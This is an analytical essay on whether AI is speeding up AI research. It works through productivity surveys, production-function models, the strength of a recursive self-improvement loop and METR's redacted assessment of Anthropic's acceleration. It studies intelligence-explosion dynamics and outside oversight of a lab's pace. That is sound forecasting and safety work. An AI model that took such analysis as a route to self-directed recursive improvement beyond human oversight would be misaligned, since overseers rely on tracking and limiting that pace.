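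A company's staff surveys can be wrong in either direction. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but a survey designed to rule out a dangerous ability can lead them to underestimate what AI could do.

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. A few very high answers can produce an average like this. For example, if nine employees say they are three times as productive and one says 93 times, the mean is 12.

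METR saw the polls during a review of Anthropic in which it concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR judged the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was also much more cautious than the people polled, writing that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

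### Which figures a forecast can use

| Measure | Likely error as an estimate of researchers' uplift in 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Too low | Old models, and code the programmers knew very well |
| METR's second trial | Too low | Programmers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most |
| Amount of code | Much too high | Coding is only part of research, and some of the new code has little value |
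| Kwa's conversion of code into research | Could be either | Depends on β, the value of the code and AI's help with other work |
| Share of work done by AI | Does not measure uplift | Says nothing about how much more gets done |
| Self-reported speed | Too high | People count tasks they would otherwise have skipped |
| Self-reported value | Probably too high | People misjudge how they would have done without AI |

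An uplift of about 1.5 to 3 is a reasonable starting point for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026. Rush's objections put Kwa's estimate near the bottom of that range, and help with work other than coding could raise it to the top or slightly beyond. METR's survey gives similar figures for value, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Kwa assumes that researchers know which code is worth writing and the survey assumes that people know how much their work is worth. If AI makes people overvalue what they produce, both estimates will be too high.

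The 12-fold figure should have almost no influence on the level of a forecast. The doubling since the previous poll is probably overstated. A constant bias would cancel out when one result is divided by the other, but this bias probably grows. As AI makes more tasks easy, people add more low-value work, and the gap between their speed and their useful output widens.

Forecasters also need to know how fast uplift is rising, and the trials cannot show this. METR tested only ten programmers twice, and their second result is biased. In METR's survey, the median uplift in value was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, but respondents gave both answers in 2026, so the first relies on memory. They also predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether that prediction matches what they report then.

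A trial in which an AI company's researchers worked with and without AI would be much better evidence. METR says such a trial would be extremely informative, but The Decoder reports that it is hard to organise. The company would have to slow down some of its own research, and the researchers who gain most from AI would have the strongest reason to refuse to take part.

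## From faster researchers to faster progress

An uplift of two does not make AI improve twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, part of each new model's improvement comes from a larger training run, and good ideas may get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. Economists describe these effects with equations borrowed from the study of ordinary industrial research. For AI, some of the numbers in these equations are little better than guesses, and much of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about those numbers.

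### When only part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. Coding now takes a sixteenth of the original total time and her other work still takes half, so she finishes in 56% of the time. That makes her 1.78 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double her speed.

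Kwa got an uplift of 2.8 from an eightfold increase in code. This is higher than Amdahl's law would give, because the law assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, while in his model researchers can substitute extra code for some of the other work. The pace of research also depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

### How far labour can replace computing power

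A research production function relates the output of research to what a company puts in. In the simplest version, L is research labour, including the work AI does, and E is computing power for experiments:

research output = L^α × E^(1−α)

If the two inputs have equal weight (α = ½), doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.6 times as fast.

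This is the Cobb-Douglas form again, which puts no limit on progress because enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. In the more general model, extra labour can raise progress only up to a limit when σ, the ease of substituting one input for the other, is below 1. The table gives labour and computing power equal weights and holds computing power fixed.

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Labour needed to double research output | Labour needed to triple it | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
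|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times | None |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 times | 9 times | None |
| 0.71 | 5.2 times | 22 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | Out of reach | Out of reach | 2 times |

AI researchers tend to think chips are the bottleneck. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments, so faster researchers would add nothing in their model. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, so the model is not evidence that faster researchers wouldn't help.

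In the best-known attempt to measure σ, Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments are still informative, companies can run vastly more of them than they could ten years ago, so chips would be plentiful relative to people and extra labour should be very valuable. If only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, companies can run few more than before, because the models have grown too. The historical rise in computing power is consistent with both possibilities.

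### When ideas get harder to find

Software efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of capability. The return to research, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and chips for experiments are not a bottleneck. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. With twice the workforce, it therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but the doublings get further apart. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

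| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 10.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That can't happen, because companies need time to train and test each model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the loop, as the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. An r above 1 is therefore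 a reason to expect progress to speed up, but not a jump to unlimited intelligence.

When chips are scarce, r has to be higher for progress to reinforce itself. If labour and experiments have equal weight and the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research output by a factor of only √2, and the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. The threshold returns to 1 if, as Forethought suggests, better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that doubling software efficiency doubles both inputs. This holds only as long as researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use less compute.

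### Cotra's route from a doubling to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and worked backward to the uplift this would require. She is on METR's staff but did not work on its report or see the unredacted version.

Cotra first separates software from hardware. She treats capability as the product of training computing power and "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term for algorithmic improvements that have the same effect as extra chips. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration, so software must account for all of it. If software supplied a share s of the earlier growth, it must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for total growth to double. That is 3 times as fast if s is a half and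 2.5 times if s is two-thirds, which matches her range of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Next she assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. Labour then has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. Anthropic has been using up easy improvements faster than before, while its human workforce has grown at about the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. At that level, researchers work as if in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside. This is worth much more than ten times the staff, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating.

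The table shows how the result of her second step changes if an assumption fails. Each row changes only one of them.

| Cotra's assumption | Alternative | Labour uplift needed, before diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| All as she has them | None | 4 to 9 |
| Capabilities grow twice as fast | They grow 1.3 times as fast | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Labour has a weight of one-half | Two-thirds | 2.8 to 5.2 |
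| Labour has a weight of one-half | One-third | 8 to 27 |
| Labour replaces chips fairly easily (σ = 1) | σ = 0.71 | 5.2 to 22 |
| Experiment computing power kept to its old trend | It is twice as high as the trend | 2 to 4.5 |

The lower figure for capability growth is plausible. METR's researchers would not be surprised by a true acceleration of either 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The last row matters because Cotra relies on a statement about training, and a company can also speed up its research by allocating more chips to experiments.

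Other estimates of the conversion are close to Cotra's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's first two steps, with a software share of a half to two-thirds, give 1.5 to 1.7. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55, close to Cotra's one-half.

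This calculation is harder to reconcile with the evidence on uplift. An uplift of 1.5 to 3, the range suggested for mid-2026, would make capabilities grow only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast under Cotra's first two steps. The gap could exist because Anthropic's newer internal models help much more than those of mid-2026, because something other than AI caused a good part of the acceleration, or because the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate. Cotra finds it striking that her result is close to the 12-fold uplift in Anthropic's staff polls, but the polls are too unreliable for the agreement to add much support.

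Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r and on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research.

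Forethought's case that faster progress would compound rests on how fast software has improved. The computing power needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14), not counting improvements made after the initial training. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, although cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of that. Forethought uses a halving time of six months for both training and running. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

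The conclusion is sensitive to how fast both software and research effort grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If staff numbers are used to measure research effort, a six-month doubling time for software gives an r of 1.3 to 2, but an eight-month doubling time gives 0.95 to 1.5. Counting only staff also overstates r, because it credits them with progress that needed more chips.

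Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as a research input too. They put the yearly growth of research inputs at about threefold, the same as their figure for algorithmic progress, so r is about 1. They measure capability with Epoch's capabilities index, the ECI, and estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The strength of the loop is then a product of three numbers:

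loop strength = r × (proportional gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5

A strength above 1 means that each gain in capability leads to a larger one, even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. With r = 1, this happens when one ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

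To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If uplift had since reached the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added about 9%. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

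The 9% corresponds to a loop strength of 0.56, but this assumes that an uplift to labour raises total research output by the same factor. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold uplift only doubles research output, and the strength falls to 0.28. At that same weight, an uplift of 1.5 to 3 gives a strength of 0.08 to 0.22, so the loop would have to be roughly 4.5 to 12 times stronger to sustain itself.

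Naam claims it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, and one of his charts draws on the same model. His figure is therefore reasonable as an average for the period up to mid-2026. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

But an average understates the recent rate if the effect is rising. Suppose AI gave no uplift during the first eight of those 16 points and a fourfold uplift by the end of the second eight. The average would still be 9% per point, but the rate over the second eight would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising and call for someone to keep measuring it.

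A loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still make a large difference. At a strength of one-half, a one-point gain from outside, such as a larger stock of chips, leads to another half point, then a quarter, and so on, totaling two points, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. If Anthropic's doubled pace lasts and AI is responsible for all of it, the loop has about this strength and would need to become only twice as strong to sustain itself, instead of 5 to 10 times as strong. Naam published his estimate in September, before METR's report. However, one year of doubled growth doesn't establish the loop's strength, because a sudden rise in uplift can also cause a burst of progress that fades as the easy ideas run out.

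There are other feedback loops besides software. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI can help design and manufacture those chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that these loops could drive an intelligence explosion even if software alone could not. They would take longer, because factories and power plants take longer to build than software.

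### Losses and missing data

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential. He argues that progress would explode only if models could keep improving their successors, each improvement led to a bigger one, and the process lost no efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions. For example, agents are good at lowering a single error score, but a model with a better score is not always more useful. By his account, more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, where researchers have to make many methods work together without damaging the model's other abilities.

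Such losses multiply, so a loop with a strength of 1.3 falls to 0.8 if three successive steps each lose 15%. But human researchers have always faced the gap between a better score and a better model, so estimates based on past progress already include much of this loss. Lambert's argument is a reason to lower these estimates further only if the losses are greater for AI than for people or grow as AI takes over more of the work. The failures in open-ended research suggest that the losses may be greater for AI, at least for now.

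Data may also be scarce for work that is hard to check. A company can generate millions of attempts at a coding task and train on those that pass an automatic test, but it has no such test for the choice of a research direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering and more material for post-training. If he is right, a company that can't get data on research judgement may be unable to automate it.

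Two things could ease a data shortage. Ho and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues also cite, argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. AI systems could also help build new training tasks, though this argument is stronger for coding and mathematics than for tasks that require judgement, where someone still has to supply a reliable grade.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at optimising code while improving slowly at messier work. But if finding better algorithms also requires judgement that is hard to check, the loop stalls.

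Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, overall efficiency can at most double, because the other process still needs as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too. That may happen, since a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would remove the shortage of data.

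### Why r is so uncertain, and how to measure it

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The next table combines the estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues with their assumption that research inputs triple each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort per ECI point needed for a self-sustaining loop |
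|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training, used by Cunningham and colleagues | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The gain of 9% per point would already be enough on the highest estimate, but it would have to be almost five times as large on the lowest. The growth of research inputs is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If those agents already account for a large part of the research budget, inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year and r is lower, but companies do not publish the breakdown.

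Past progress may also be a poor guide to progress with fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates fill the first two rows, found that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If some improvements work only at ever larger scale, they stop adding to progress when computing power stops growing. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have found different improvements.

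The most direct experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Doubling the labour is probably too small a change to show which value of σ is right. With equal weights, it raises output 1.41 times if σ is 1, 1.38 times if it is 0.71 and 1.33 times if it is 0.5. No manager could tell these apart, although extra labour can raise output without limit in the first case and can never more than double it in the last. With ten times the labour, the figures are 3.2, 2.4 and 1.8, which an experiment might distinguish. Only AI could supply that much extra labour cheaply, but agents that choose poor experiments would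 make labour look less valuable than it is, so the result would apply only to current agents.

Another proposal is a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to research productivity. With models one ECI point apart, the trial would have to detect a difference of about 15%, which is smaller than the margin of error in METR's first trial of programmers. A ten-point gap would be easier to detect, since the better model should make research about four times as productive as the other at 15% per point, or about 2.4 times at 9%. But researchers would have to spend months working with the much weaker model, and many might refuse, as some programmers did in METR's second trial.

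## METR's assessment of whether Anthropic's progress is accelerating

If AI is already speeding up AI research, a company's models should be improving faster than they used to. METR looked for this at Anthropic, using the company's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check some of the evidence for the faster pace, but very little of the evidence for its cause.

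### How an index measures the pace of progress

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR relied on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' scores link their benchmarks.

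Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and s is 0.2 for both. A model with a capability of 140 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model at 150 would score 98% and 50%. Most of the evidence that the second model is better comes from the hard benchmark. As models master the older tests, the index depends more and more on the few that remain hard, so faults in those tests affect the index more.

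The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. A straight line on the index therefore represents steady exponential progress, and a steeper line means that the doublings come more often. To measure acceleration, an analyst compares the slopes before and after some date:

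acceleration = points gained per year after the date / points gained per year before it

The ratio is misleading if a point represents less progress at the top of the scale than at the bottom. It also depends on the date that separates the two periods and on how far back the earlier one goes. A single jump can also look like a faster trend. If models normally gain 15 points a year and one release adds an extra 10, that year's gain is 1.7 times the usual one, even though the pace is the same before and after.

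These patterns are hard to tell apart in Epoch AI's public index. According to Epoch, the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In another analysis, Epoch found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

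### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the assessment, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and grading guides. It also shared records of computing power used for training, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and spending on AI agents, along with staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld data in a few cases. Lorica (2026)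 points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR therefore depended on scores that Anthropic had produced.

METR calculated from those scores that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using non-public evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the central judgement to most, but not all, of the staff involved.

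METR's findings differ in how directly the data support them.

| Finding | Measured or inferred | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| The AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | Measured from Anthropic's own scores | Outsiders can test released models but not unreleased ones |
| The overall pace on well-specified tasks about doubled | Inferred from the AECI and other internal evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence |
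| Training computing power did not start growing faster | Measured from Anthropic's records | Outsiders cannot inspect the records |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration | Inferred from interviews, surveys and internal evidence | Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons |
| No major bottleneck will stop further progress for 12 months | Inferred, and METR is not confident of it | Anthropic redacted the analysis |

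### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 lies well above 1, so random scatter around the trend line probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from METR's choice of how to analyse the scores. Lorica and Bot Mutiny both report that the central estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. At 1.1, Anthropic would have made in a year the progress that previously took it about 13 months, a difference few people would notice.

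The estimate also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. A drop of this size would result if Anthropic's true earlier progress had been about a third faster than its scores suggest. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so including the rivals' scores distorts the trend. The better estimate is 1.4 if the first explanation is right and 1.9 if the second is.

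METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae. One possible reason is that OpenAI released a reasoning model in September 2024 and Anthropic did not follow until February 2025. If Anthropic was behind for part of the baseline period, some of its later acceleration was catching up. This is a reasonable objection when judging Anthropic's own trend, but the baseline was not a slow period for AI as a whole, because it begins just as progress across the industry was speeding up.

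Tuning to benchmarks could inflate the result in another way. If a company starts tuning its models harder, its recent progress looks faster than it is, whereas a constant amount of tuning raises every score and has little effect on the slope. The AECI also covers tasks that software or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. METR addresses this mostly by limiting its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", a qualification that many people left out when they repeated the finding.

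The latest part of the trend rests on very few models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. These models raised the estimated acceleration above the 1.7 reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's published document on that model's abilities and risks. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because METR had data from newer models.

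The internal models also matter because, as Mowshowitz concedes, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single leap and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real and that the internal models rule out this explanation. They are evidence against it, but three models trained within about three months can't settle the question. If Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year, they would gain under 4 points in three months at the old rate and 7.5 at twice that rate. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model on Epoch AI's public index, which gives Gemini 3 Pro a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's scores may be more precise, because the company can run every model on the same tests, but the next few models will show more clearly whether the faster pace has lasted.

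### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this number is very uncertain. At that share, if the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast as before. If the pace has instead risen to 1.9 times what it was, which is the AECI's figure, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

METR bases this guess partly on its confidence that Anthropic's training computing power did not begin to grow faster. Companies usually get better models by training them with more computing power, so faster growth could have explained the acceleration. METR also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, although they are hard to interpret. Staff could sincerely give such answers even if AI had helped much less, as the errors in self-reported productivity show.

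The sequence of events makes it harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025, and that AI later became the main cause. Anthropic attributed Mythos's leap in capability to human effort and gave few details. METR's account could be right if the earlier causes faded while AI's contribution grew, but a single slope for the whole year would look the same if those causes had continued. To tell which happened, readers would need a record of what caused each improvement. METR saw some data of this kind, but Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing AI is now the main cause.

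Several critics work for Anthropic's competitors. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, names two others, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. All three gave personal views. Between them, Holtz and Krier objected that the public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

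Ball develops the objection about computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company also needs it to run its models while they write code, design experiments, produce training data and analyse results. Every leading laboratory has expanded this second use enormously since METR's baseline period.

This is only partly an objection to METR's conclusion. Ball agrees that AI is speeding up AI development, and progress that Anthropic gets by spending more on running AI research agents is still due to AI. But the distinction matters for forecasts, because if each gain in speed requires much more spending on computing power, progress will slow when Anthropic cannot increase its spending further.

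Growth in computing power for experiments is a more serious rival explanation, because it would speed up research even if the agents contributed nothing. In the simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, experiments alone could double the pace of progress only if their computing power had risen to between six and nine times its old trend. METR would probably have noticed such an extraordinary increase in the records it had access to. But if the pace has really risen only 1.3-fold, computing power a little over twice its old trend would be enough to explain it. Confidence that AI is the cause therefore depends on confidence that the acceleration is large.

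Ball also suspects that the well-specified tasks are usually specified by human researchers, who follow objectives set by managers. He calls this "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as railways carried the materials for new railways. "Strong recursion" would mean that AI plans and develops its own successor, and he sees almost no evidence of that. METR's findings are consistent with his view. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

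### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It could also freely state its main conclusions about risk, so the redactions did not change those conclusions, though they hid METR's reasons for them.

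According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

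This is a good reason to withhold technical methods but a weaker one to withhold summary figures, such as how many improvements in a training run began with an AI's idea, unless those figures would also reveal the methods. Outsiders cannot judge whether they would, because METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic removed.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the data and, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That makes their conclusion more persuasive than if they had reported what they already believed, and some critics are wrong to treat it as little more than an assertion. But Mowshowitz is also wrong to read METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. METR states that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's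 are unsure how to put it together. The hidden evidence convinced most of the team that the pace had about doubled, but it evidently did not narrow their range much, since they still considered factors of 1.3 and 3 plausible.

A second evaluator could check METR's reasoning without making anything public. Researchers from another organisation could examine the same data and estimate AI's share before learning METR's answer. Agreement would be strong evidence for that answer, while an estimate of 30% would show how much it depends on who interprets the data. Mowshowitz prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

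METR may also become better placed to make this assessment. In October, Anthropic separately gave six METR employees office space and access to tools and systems similar to what its own risk staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. The announcement followed complaints that laboratories have too much influence over reviews of their own work because they control both access and publication. METR takes no payment, but it still needs the companies' permission to see the data, so the complaint applies to it too.

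### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's own statements about the pace of its research changed considerably during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | AI's measured uplift was about a tenth of what a doubling would require |
| August | Public risk report | AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, with more than 2 plausible |
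| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| November 5 | METR | AECI growth of 1.9, and an overall judgement of about 2 |

Some of these figures describe how much AI speeds up research, others describe how fast an index is rising, and the one for Opus 5.5 is a minimum, so they do not form a trend. But they show that by August Anthropic privately considered a doubling possible. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the same private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

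The public wording was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but "about 2" would have been more informative than "not yet 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to a version of the Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. In May, METR had complained that the company's February report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration altogether.

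Anthropic's April statement is hard to reconcile with METR's result. The company's employees reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the statement put the uplift needed to double progress at ten times that, or roughly 40. Redwood Research doubted this at the time and guessed that about five would be enough. The October staff polls gave an uplift of only 12, and even that is probably too high. If the April figure was right, AI cannot have doubled Anthropic's progress by October, and a large part of the acceleration has another cause. Otherwise, the April calculation was far too pessimistic about what faster researchers can achieve. Cotra's estimate that a doubling now takes about a tenfold uplift is much closer to Redwood's view than to Anthropic's.

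### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The exact figure matters because Anthropic has tied a safety commitment to it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models become more capable. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 defines a threshold of dramatically accelerated progress, which is met when two conditions both hold. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the increase is plausibly attributable to AI that automates research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

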